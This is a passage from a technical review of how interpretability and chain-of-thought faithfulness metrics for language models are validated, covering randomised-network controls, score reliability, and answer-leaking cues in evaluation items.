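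Zaman and Srivastava ran seven faithfulness tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each cell lists the result for Qwen first, then Gemma. CC-SHAP appears twice because it applies to both explanations written after the answer and reasoning written before it.

| Faithfulness test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.56 |
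| Simulatability | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Early answering | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
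| CC-SHAP, before the answer | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |

No test scored significantly above 0.50 for every model and task. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.50 in all eight cases, but the margin was always small and was significant in only five. On multi-hop reasoning, no test scored significantly above 0.50, though that task had only 200 questions, too few to detect a small advantage.

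### Failed edits and ties

The explanation labelled as true is only true if the edit worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether that explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the false one. It nearly always was in fact-checking, but less than half the time in the analogy task, probably because the edits contradicted very well-known facts. If a model still treats Paris as the capital of France, both explanations of its answer could be true, so preferring either one would not be an error.

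The analogy results are therefore best ignored, including CC-SHAP's 0.94 for Gemma, the highest figure in the table. The main conclusion still holds without them, because no test reliably did better than chance on the other three tasks either.

Even the reassuring result for fact-checking needs some caution, because in the main experiments the researchers edited the model by stating the new fact in its prompt. An explanation that repeats this fact is bound to be predictable, whether or not the model used the fact to answer.

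Simulatability and counterfactual edits score near zero because their results are so coarse that the two explanations usually tie, and the formula counts a tie as a loss. A yes-or-no test that passed each explanation at random with probability p would pass the true one and fail the false one with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so comparing these tests with 0.50 is unfair. Giving half a point for a tie would fix this.

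Replacing yes-or-no results with graded ones raised scores sharply. On fact-checking with Qwen, the score for early answering rose from 0.03 to 0.75 and the score for filler tokens from 0.01 to 0.82. A test that ties on nearly every pair is useless for choosing between explanations, but that is a different fault from preferring the false one.

Some graded tests gave the false explanation a higher score than the true one. The filler tokens test scored 0.27 for Gemma on object counting, and only 0.08 for the largest model tried, Qwen 2.5 72B. This test treats a bigger change in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness. A false explanation contradicts the edited facts, so it may shift the probability more, and therefore score higher, than a true one that adds little to what the model already has.

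### How much the results depend on the edit

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the experiment with MEMIT, which changes a model's weights instead of its prompt. The new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.90 to 0.96, which they take as a sign that the editing method matters little. But most of that correlation comes from two tests that score near zero with both methods. Without those two, the correlation for fact-checking is about −0.4. The score for filler tokens fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and the score for early answering fell from 0.75 to 0.48.

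The filler-tokens and early-answering scores also fell, to 0.48 and 0.50, when Qwen wrote its own explanations instead of receiving prepared ones. The two strongest fact-checking scores therefore depend on combining prompt editing with prepared explanations.

Paraphrasing did better on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 72B, where it scored 0.75 for fact-checking, 0.94 for object counting and 0.62 for multi-hop reasoning, all significantly above 0.50. It failed only on the analogy task, where it scored 0.40. The researchers found no consistent effect of size across the four tests, and the 32B model scored only 0.52 for both fact-checking and multi-hop reasoning. But the edits seemed more reliable in larger models, so the poor main results may be partly due to the small models rather than the tests. Paraphrasing would be the first test to try again on a current model.

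### Tasks that reveal the computation

Another way to get known answers is to choose tasks where the output shows what the model must have worked out. Suppose a model is asked for the last letter of France's capital. If it answers correctly, it has presumably identified Paris, so written reasoning that doesn't mention Paris leaves out a step.

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, used this principle to build BonaFide, a benchmark of 3,066 labelled chains of thought from 13 tasks and 10 models. The labels cover whole chains and single steps. Most of the tests they evaluated performed close to chance, and accuracy fell on longer chains. Two different tests had the best AUROC, one with 0.70 for whole chains and the other with 0.59 for single steps. Neither did well across settings, and both needed a lot of compute.

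These results fit the weak agreement between causal tests and expert labels in *FaithCoT-Bench*. The three sources of labels have different weaknesses: experts judge from the text, edits can fail, and revealing tasks are a special kind of task. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, agreement between such different methods is better evidence than any one alone, so bad labels are unlikely to explain all the poor results.

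Some researchers test metrics with much less known in advance. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) predicted which of two models should be more faithful, then checked whether its own metrics agreed. The models differed significantly on every metric, but one metric, which blocks the model's attention to test whether the written reasoning was necessary, ranked them in the wrong order. The check exposed this problem, but a metric with no validity would have an even chance of ordering two models correctly, so passing is only weak evidence that a metric is valid.

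### How far built cases resemble real ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a "lower-bound test". Its activations are sums of feature directions, as SAEs assume. An SAE design that can't recover the features there is unlikely to do so in a real language model, where the assumption may hold only roughly. One design, matching pursuit, reconstructed the artificial activations better by exploiting interference between features, without learning the true ones, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have preferred it.

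Failing on constructed test cases is strong evidence against a metric only when those cases are easier than real ones. The simulated neurons in NeuronEval are easier because they match their concepts perfectly. A metric that can't distinguish a correct explanation from one twice as broad on these neurons won't do so on real hidden neurons, which match their concepts less cleanly.

A faithfulness test might do badly on edited models but better on normal ones. A model edited to say that Berlin is the capital of France still has everything else it learned about Paris, and the conflict could disturb its answers in ways that ordinary reasoning wouldn't. BonaFide avoids this problem because it doesn't edit the models, which makes its poor results more worrying.

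Success on constructed cases transfers less easily to real models, because constructed cases tend to be simpler. Each InterpBench model contains one circuit, and the paper suggests that including several would be more realistic. A real language model runs many circuits at once, often through the same components. FIND includes 60 functions that respond to either of two topics, but real polysemantic neurons can respond to more than two.

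Built cases also leave out many of the decisions people most want explained. In the loan example, the rejection is the same whether the model used income or postcode, so a benchmark like BonaFide can't include the case. A researcher could instead train one model to decide by income and another by postcode, check that the training worked, and have both cite income as the reason for the rejection. A good faithfulness test should then give the first model's explanations higher scores.

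## Random controls and repeated scoring

Two simpler checks need neither labels nor test cases with known answers. Researchers can remove what the model has learned and see whether the score drops, or they can change something that shouldn't matter, score the same feature again, and see whether the score stays the same.

### Randomised image classifiers

Checks with random networks became well known through work on saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a classifier to memorise shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normal classifier. If the maps for a CT scan classifier stay the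 same when it is trained on shuffled diagnoses, they can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers, as they should. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map however many layers they randomised, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. People could easily miss the problem by eye. With integrated gradients, another popular method, a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the signed pixel scores no longer correlated with the originals.

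The result of such a check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained classifier and looked different for a random classifier. In a photo with a single object, an outline of that object may be a reasonable map for a trained classifier, but a random classifier may produce the same outline.

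### Explanation scores for untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on SAE features. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the normal model and on four altered versions.

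| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Fully re-randomised | Replaced all weights with random numbers, keeping each matrix's mean and variance |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output |
| Step 0 | Used the weights from before training began |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but fed in a new random vector for every token |

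Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped while the noise control stayed near chance, so no one could have identified the trained model from the average scores alone.

The overlap didn't hold in the smallest models, where features from random networks scored noticeably lower than those from trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in their one-layer model. An earlier study of chess-playing transformers found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because many of its concepts are rare and tied to particular words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

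The features themselves were different too. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in the passages that activate it most. A feature that activates only on "snow" has an entropy of zero, and one that activates equally on "snow", "ice", "frost" and "sleet" has an entropy of log 4. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In the random models it stayed low, so most features there responded to one or a few tokens. The explanation scores didn't reflect this difference.

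### What a random network passes on

Explanation scores have some value despite these results. A random network still receives real text and represents every "snow" at the input by the same vector, so an SAE can find a feature that activates only on "snow". "The word snow" is a correct explanation of that feature and deserves a high score, but the score doesn't show that the network has learned anything about snow.

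Heap and colleagues show with a simple model why the structure survives. Suppose z is a long list recording which concepts are present, with nearly all its entries zero, and each column of D is the direction for one concept. The input vector is x = Dz + noise. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The list z is unchanged and only the directions are new, so an SAE can look for the same concepts as before. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in small experiments these didn't destroy the structure. Passing word vectors through a random two-layer network even made them easier to reconstruct from a few features. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve the structure of their input or add to it.

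The noise control fits this account. It kept the trained weights but removed each token's identity, and the scores fell to about chance. Explanation scores therefore respond to something real. But to find out what a model has learned, a researcher needs to know how much better its features score than a random network's, preferably excluding features that respond to a single token.

### SAEs with random parts

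Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature activates, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The researchers trained three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
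- **Frozen encoder.** Random weights determine what each feature responds to. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

For the explanation score, GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each SAE and then judged which of 100 passages activated each feature. Half of the passages activated the feature. In the main result, a restricted SAE scored 0.87 and a fully trained one scored 0.90.

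The table shows three other measures for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing finds the single feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. Guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing swaps feature values to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

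| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. No single baseline matches them on every measure, and the headline figures for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from different baselines. Across two language models and three layers, with three training runs per SAE, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two measures. They also explained more variance in all 30 comparisons. The researchers ran the explanation score only once, so its margin of error is unknown.

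The decoder baselines are also only partly random. An explanation score depends on when a feature activates, and the encoder could still learn this in both baselines. Only the frozen encoder randomises when features activate, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The limit on the soft-frozen decoder is also loose. For example, adding 0.8 times a random unit vector to 0.6 times a useful unit vector at right angles to it gives a direction that meets the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the useful vector. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

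The near-tie still matters to anyone who steers a model with the decoder directions, because it shows that a feature can have a high explanation score even if its direction is largely random. The score is therefore poor evidence that the direction means anything.

On some layers, causal editing barely distinguishes good SAEs from useless ones. One baseline on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, but it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

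Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. This low recovery is less drastic than it sounds because, with the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all activity.

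In the simpler but more worrying test, every feature was equally common. The same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them recovered just 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. On a real language model, however, the gap between restricted and fully trained versions was about the same for TopK as for the other designs, so its success on artificial data may not carry over.

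### A statistical test against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar false positives, with causes that are often harder to fix. It distinguishes four problems:

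1. Estimates are noisy, or lack a correction for multiple tests.
2. No explanation of the permitted kind fits well.
3. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
4. The measured quantity is not what the claim is about.

Treating a high explanation score as proof of learning is an example of the fourth problem.

The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should state which questions it is supposed to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error, then report how much error remains and how uncertain the result is. They should also run the whole method on B randomised networks and calculate

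p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a trained model's features have an average score of 0.85. If one of 20 random networks scores at least that high, p is 2/21, or about 0.10. If none does, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper tries this on probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, could tell positive from negative film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers can still contain the information, because the words themselves carry much of it and random layers pass it on.

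The right random network depends on the question. In a test of whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, the researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something beyond the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings as well would have mixed their contribution with that of the later layers.

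Beating a random network shows that training made a difference, but not that the explanation is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny system in which components A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output changes, which the circuit containing only B fails to predict. Intervening on each component shows that both belong in the circuit.

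According to the paper, such tests need not take much compute, which is true for probes. SAEs take more because a separate one must be trained on each random network. At the 12 GPU-hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues report, testing an SAE's average score against 20 random networks would take 240 GPU-hours. Testing 10,000 features separately, with the simplest correction for multiple tests, would require a p below 0.000005 for each feature, and so about 200,000 random networks.

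### Measuring whether a score repeats

A score can pass every random control and still change whenever someone recalculates it. The usual measure of reliability here is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Variance between features is how much the features truly differ from one another. Variance within features is how much one feature's score changes from run to run. Suppose a researcher scores three features, then repeats the scoring with a new random draw of passages. The table shows two possible outcomes.

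| Feature | First draw | New draw, scores hold up | New draw, scores change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Court cases | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Dates | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| ICC with first draw | – | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The average is the same in both outcomes, so a researcher who reported only averages would not notice that the court-case and date features had changed places. An ICC estimated from a sample can be negative even though true variances can't, usually because the true ICC is close to zero.

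Van der Ben and colleagues used the ICC to test four scores (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity) on features from two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For purity, a language model marks the passages that express the concept, and the researchers check whether the feature activates most strongly on those passages. They changed one thing in each experiment and used about 250 features. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia first, then Apertus. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or above are good.

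| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus (4 options) | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples (5) | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer model (2) | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation (3 paraphrases) | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

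Changing the example passages greatly affected every score, while rewording an explanation had little effect on any score except fuzzing. The explanations stayed similar throughout, so a researcher can't detect these score changes by comparing them.

The highest-scoring features also changed between draws from the same corpus. Two random selections of ten from 250 features would share 0.4 features on average. The top ten by simulation, detection or purity shared about that many or fewer. Someone who picked the ten best-explained features for closer study would have picked almost entirely different ones with another draw.

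Averaging over draws makes some scores more reliable. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach a reliability of 0.75. Averaging would do little for simulation or purity, whose reliability across draws was about zero.

Other setups may be more reliable than this one. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each corpus, or 320,000 tokens, while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. Nearly half of the features had fewer than ten activating passages in the main corpus. Paulo and Belrose also found that fuzzing correlated at 0.77 with human accuracy on the intruder test, which is hard to reconcile with the fuzzing results here. The highest reliability for fuzzing in the table is 0.35, and a score with that reliability can't be expected to correlate above about 0.59 with anything.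 Paulo and Belrose's version of fuzzing was probably much more reliable.

### How much the SAE design matters

In the same experiments, the SAE design accounted for little of the variance in any score. Its largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the choice of corpus accounted for 50%. The designs also ranked differently on different scores. On Pythia, the biggest gap between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the same pair differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

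These percentages probably make comparisons between designs look less reliable than they are, because such comparisons average over many features. If the errors are independent, averaging 250 features cuts the error variance to 1/250 of that for a single feature. Heap and colleagues averaged 100 features per SAE, so noise in individual fuzzing scores is unlikely to explain why trained and random networks looked alike. But averaging doesn't remove an error shared by all features. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the corpus, so two papers that use different corpora can report different averages for the same SAE.

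Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring over several draws before comparing SAEs. They treat an ICC of at least 0.5 and a top-feature overlap of at least twice chance as the minimum. The overlap threshold is too low to be much use for selecting features, because with 250 features, two top-ten lists would pass if they shared an average of 0.8 features.

### When a different corpus should change the score

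A feature's score shouldn't change with a new random sample from the same corpus, though it sometimes should with a different corpus. A feature for Python code may hardly ever activate on Wikipedia, so a low score there is weak evidence of how well the explanation works on code. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore give more weight to comparing the Pile and C4, which they treat as general web text. The top ten features by simulation score on each still overlapped less than expected by chance.

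However, changing the corpus also changes the passages, so some of that instability is ordinary sampling noise. The two experiments also aren't directly comparable. Detection on Apertus was more consistent across corpora (0.41) than across draws from a single corpus (0.07), possibly because the corpus experiment used the ten passages that activated each feature most, while each draw took ten at random from the top 100.

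Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, that a neuron can seem to have a clear meaning in one corpus and a different one in another. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated one neuron were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were historical statements that began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

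The researchers tested how common this was with sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was the top ten for some direction or ten chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in BERT's activation space, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Since random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, a coherent pattern was no evidence that a neuron was special. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

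Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT groups similar sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to come from one small cluster and have something in common. Another collection has different clusters, so its most extreme sentences in the same direction have something else in common. Some directions may track a concept within one collection but not outside it.

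Repeating the scoring on several corpora might not reveal this problem if the researcher also writes a new explanation for each corpus, as van der Ben and colleagues did. The BERT neuron might score highly for "questions about songs" on Quora and for "sentences that begin with a date" on Wikipedia. Its scores would look stable although the explanations contradict each other. To detect this, a researcher can score the Quora explanation on the Wikipedia passages. If the neuron activates strongly there on sentences that have nothing to do with songs, the score should fall.

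## How reference data are gamed and overfitted

A score can be high and repeatable for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The test items may contain clues to their own answers, or the explainer may have trained on the same score later used to evaluate it. Researchers can also try so many metrics on one set of labels that one of them matches the labels by chance.

### Test items that give away the answer

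Chen looked for giveaways in fuzzing, where a scorer judges whether the marked words in a passage fit the explanation. Chen took 500 random features from GPT-2 small and 1,001 scoring runs by language models from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations and scores for SAE features.

Each run has 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones. The activating passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation falls on the ninth token, which is the middle one. Fuzzing marks the active tokens, so the middle token is nearly always marked. In the non-activating passages, the software picks tokens to mark with a random number generator, but it restarts the generator from the same point every time, so the marks land in the same few places and almost never in the middle. Someone who answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked would get nearly every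 item right without seeing the explanation.

Counting the marks works almost as well. The non-activating GPT-2 passages averaged 3.6 marks and the activating ones 1.9, although Neuronpedia's description of the score says that both kinds have the same proportion of highlighted tokens. They differ because the software counts every active token to set the number of marks in a non-activating passage, but in an activating passage it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's peak activation.

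The table gives balanced accuracy for three sets of fuzzing items. The third set comes from the current version of delphi, the software that grew out of Paulo and colleagues' work.

| Items | Rule using one position | Rule using the number of marks | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
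| Current delphi, 50 features | 0.978 | 0.944 | – |

Delphi no longer centres its passages by default, but it always marks the same position in non-activating passages. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark at that position, so the marked position now reveals whether a passage is activating.

The stored runs don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in non-activating passages were really scattered at random, the middle-token rule would average 0.880 on the GPT-2 items, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. The result for the number of marks is more reliable because it doesn't depend on their positions.

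OpenAI's simulation data give away part of the answer in a different way, by listing each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. GPT-4 couldn't have used this rule because it never saw the order of the passages. Chen came up with the rule after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat optimistic.

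### How much a cue can add

The most that any rule can achieve from the marks alone is

BA ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

BA is balanced accuracy, and TV is the total variation distance between the marks in activating and non-activating passages. To find TV, add up the absolute differences between the two distributions and halve the total. Suppose the number of marks varies like this:

| Marks in the passage | Activating | Non-activating | Difference |
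|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| 3 | 20% | 70% | 50 points |

TV is half of 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5, or 0.5, so no rule based on the number of marks can score above 0.75. Answering "yes" when a passage has one or two marks reaches that limit, because it is right on 80% of activating passages and 70% of the others. If the two distributions were identical, TV would be 0 and every such rule would score 0.5. An average score of 0.979 requires a TV of at least 0.958, so the mark counts in the two kinds of passage hardly overlapped.

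Simulation needs a different calculation. Its correlation pools tokens from all the passages, so it rewards a simulator both for telling which passages activate the feature and for finding the right tokens inside them. Chen separates the two:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

The first term is the within-passage part, where r_w is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average. The second is the between-passage part, where r_b is the correlation between the passages' averages. η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

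Suppose a snow feature is tested on two passages, "Heavy snow fell overnight" and "The committee met Tuesday". Its activation is 8 on "snow" and 0 on the other seven words. A simulator that predicts 1 for every word of the first passage and 0 for every word of the second scores 0.38, although it doesn't identify which word activates the feature. A simulator that predicts 8 for "fell" and 0 for everything else scores −0.14. It also picks the right passage, but it scores lower because it puts its whole prediction on the wrong word instead of spreading it across the passage.

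On the OpenAI neurons, someone who knew each passage's average activation and nothing about individual tokens would score 0.288. GPT-4 scored well below that, as did Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text, which scored 0.197. About 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 came from the between-passage part of the score, so Jev was mainly better at telling passages apart.

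### Whether the cues change conclusions

These flaws may not have affected the published scores much. A language model that gets no feedback has no obvious way to learn that the ninth token matters. Chen examined the rare items where the middle mark suggested the wrong answer, 16 for each of three language models. Each model accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages that had no mark in the middle, and rejected all five non-activating passages that had one. It is less clear that the models ignored the number of marks. They did better on features where counting marks worked better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have used the count, or those features may be easier.

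In a preregistered test, Jev scored 49 features on the stored passages and again on new passages without the position cue. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The scores on the stored passages had a lower correlation, 0.51, with the middle-token rule's scores. Chen had planned to report harm only if the second correlation was clearly higher than the first, so the test did not show that the cue changed the ranking of features.

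This test could miss a moderate effect. When Chen ran it on made-up rankings that mixed the cue with the true scores, it detected harm only once the cue's weight reached 0.6. The average score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones. The new passages were longer and included more non-activating text, so the cue may not explain the whole drop. Even so, comparing scores from different pipelines looks riskier than ranking features within one pipeline.

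Chen trained a small model on the stored passages to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same model trained without any explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the new passages, the score of the model trained with explanations dropped to 0.193. A small scorer trained on stored data is likely to learn where in a passage activation usually peaks.

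### Removing the cues

Chen first tried joining four stored passages into a longer one, but this only moved the peaks to four predictable places. Predicting activity at those places scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476. Cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random position, solved the problem. The middle-token rule then scored 0.003, and even the best single position, chosen afterwards, scored 0.015.

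Recomputing activations for new windows can give wrong values if the text doesn't start with a special token. GPT-2 small responds unusually strongly to the first token in its input, so the special token has to take that position instead of the text's own first token. Chen's activations on the stored passages had a median correlation with Neuronpedia's values of only 0.08 without the special token, compared with 0.98 with it.

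For fuzzing, the proposed fix is to copy each non-activating passage's marks from a randomly chosen activating passage of the same length. The position and number of marks then don't indicate whether a passage is activating, so any rule based on them has an expected score of 0.5. Chen proved this but didn't build the items. The marked words would still be a cue, since copied marks could land on "of" or "the", while real marks tend to fall on more meaningful words.

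Scoring with a shuffled explanation, taken from another feature, shows whether the scorer uses the explanation at all. On the new windows, shuffling reduced Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and that of the open model Llama 3.1 8B from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models were evidently using the explanations. But a shuffled explanation is usually about something unrelated, so this test doesn't show that a scorer can tell "snow" from "winter weather". Chen also recommends reporting, beside every score, how well the best explanation-free rule does. This takes almost no extra work and would have exposed the fuzzing problem years ago.

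### Explainers trained on the score

Chen found another fault in delphi while replicating its code. The software uses the same random seed to choose passages for the explainer and for the test, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature. If an explanation fits all 10 of those and 70% of the rest, its accuracy rises from 70% to 76%. Chen didn't measure the real effect, but the overlap would favour explainers that stick too closely to their examples.

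An explainer trained on the score gets a much bigger advantage. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a language model to write an explanation directly from a feature's direction:

1. The explainer writes six candidate explanations of a feature.
2. Another language model writes four short texts to fit each candidate.
3. The researchers run the texts through the model being studied. A candidate's reward is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
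4. They train the explainer to prefer the best candidate to a clearly worse one, then repeat the process with the improved explainer.

The main evaluation, generative accuracy, is very similar to the reward. A language model writes ten sentences from the explanation, and the score is the share of them that activate the feature to at least half of its highest recorded activation. On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained explainer scored 58%, compared with 56% for explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for the default explanations on Neuronpedia. He and colleagues sensibly used different prompts for training and evaluation to limit leakage, but the two tasks are still nearly the same.

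Neither task penalises an explanation for being too narrow. If the snow feature activates most strongly on "heavy snow", then "the phrase 'heavy snow'" gets full marks even though it leaves out ice and frost. Another explanation in the paper is about film titles containing the word "Hates". A test sentence with three such titles activated the feature at 12.4, about four times the highest activation stored on Neuronpedia. The explainer has clearly found a trigger, but the feature might respond just as well to "hates" outside film titles, and the reward gives no incentive to check.

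Training harder on activations may make explanations worse by other measures. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per feature from two to six to ten, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell. The output score is further removed from the reward. To compute it, the researchers amplify the feature while the model writes, and a judge has to pick the resulting text out of three sets using only the explanation. The researchers acknowledge the trade-off and settle on six candidates. Training still improved both measures overall. On the Llama layer, the first round raised the output score by 5 points and a score for whether the explanation's texts activate the feature by 20.

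The human evaluation is better evidence because it differs more from the reward. Three annotators read an explanation and two similar texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it at all, and chose the text they thought would activate the feature. Guessing would get 25 out of 50 right on average.

| Explanations | Average correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 |
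| Claude | 40.7 |
| GPT | 37.3 |
| Activation oracle | 31.7 |
| Neuronpedia default | 31.0 |

The lead over the default explanations is too large to be luck, so the training produced explanations that people can use. The lead over Claude is three answers, which chance could easily produce with 50 features. Using similar texts was a good choice because it catches explanations that are too broad. But an overly narrow explanation would still do well, since the correct text always activated the feature strongly. Adding texts with weak activations would fix this, as would having a separate model score the explanations on ordinary passages from the full range of activations.

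Other trained explainers need the same kind of check. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) reports that its fine-tuned explainer's descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. This result doesn't show whether people would rate the two as equally accurate.

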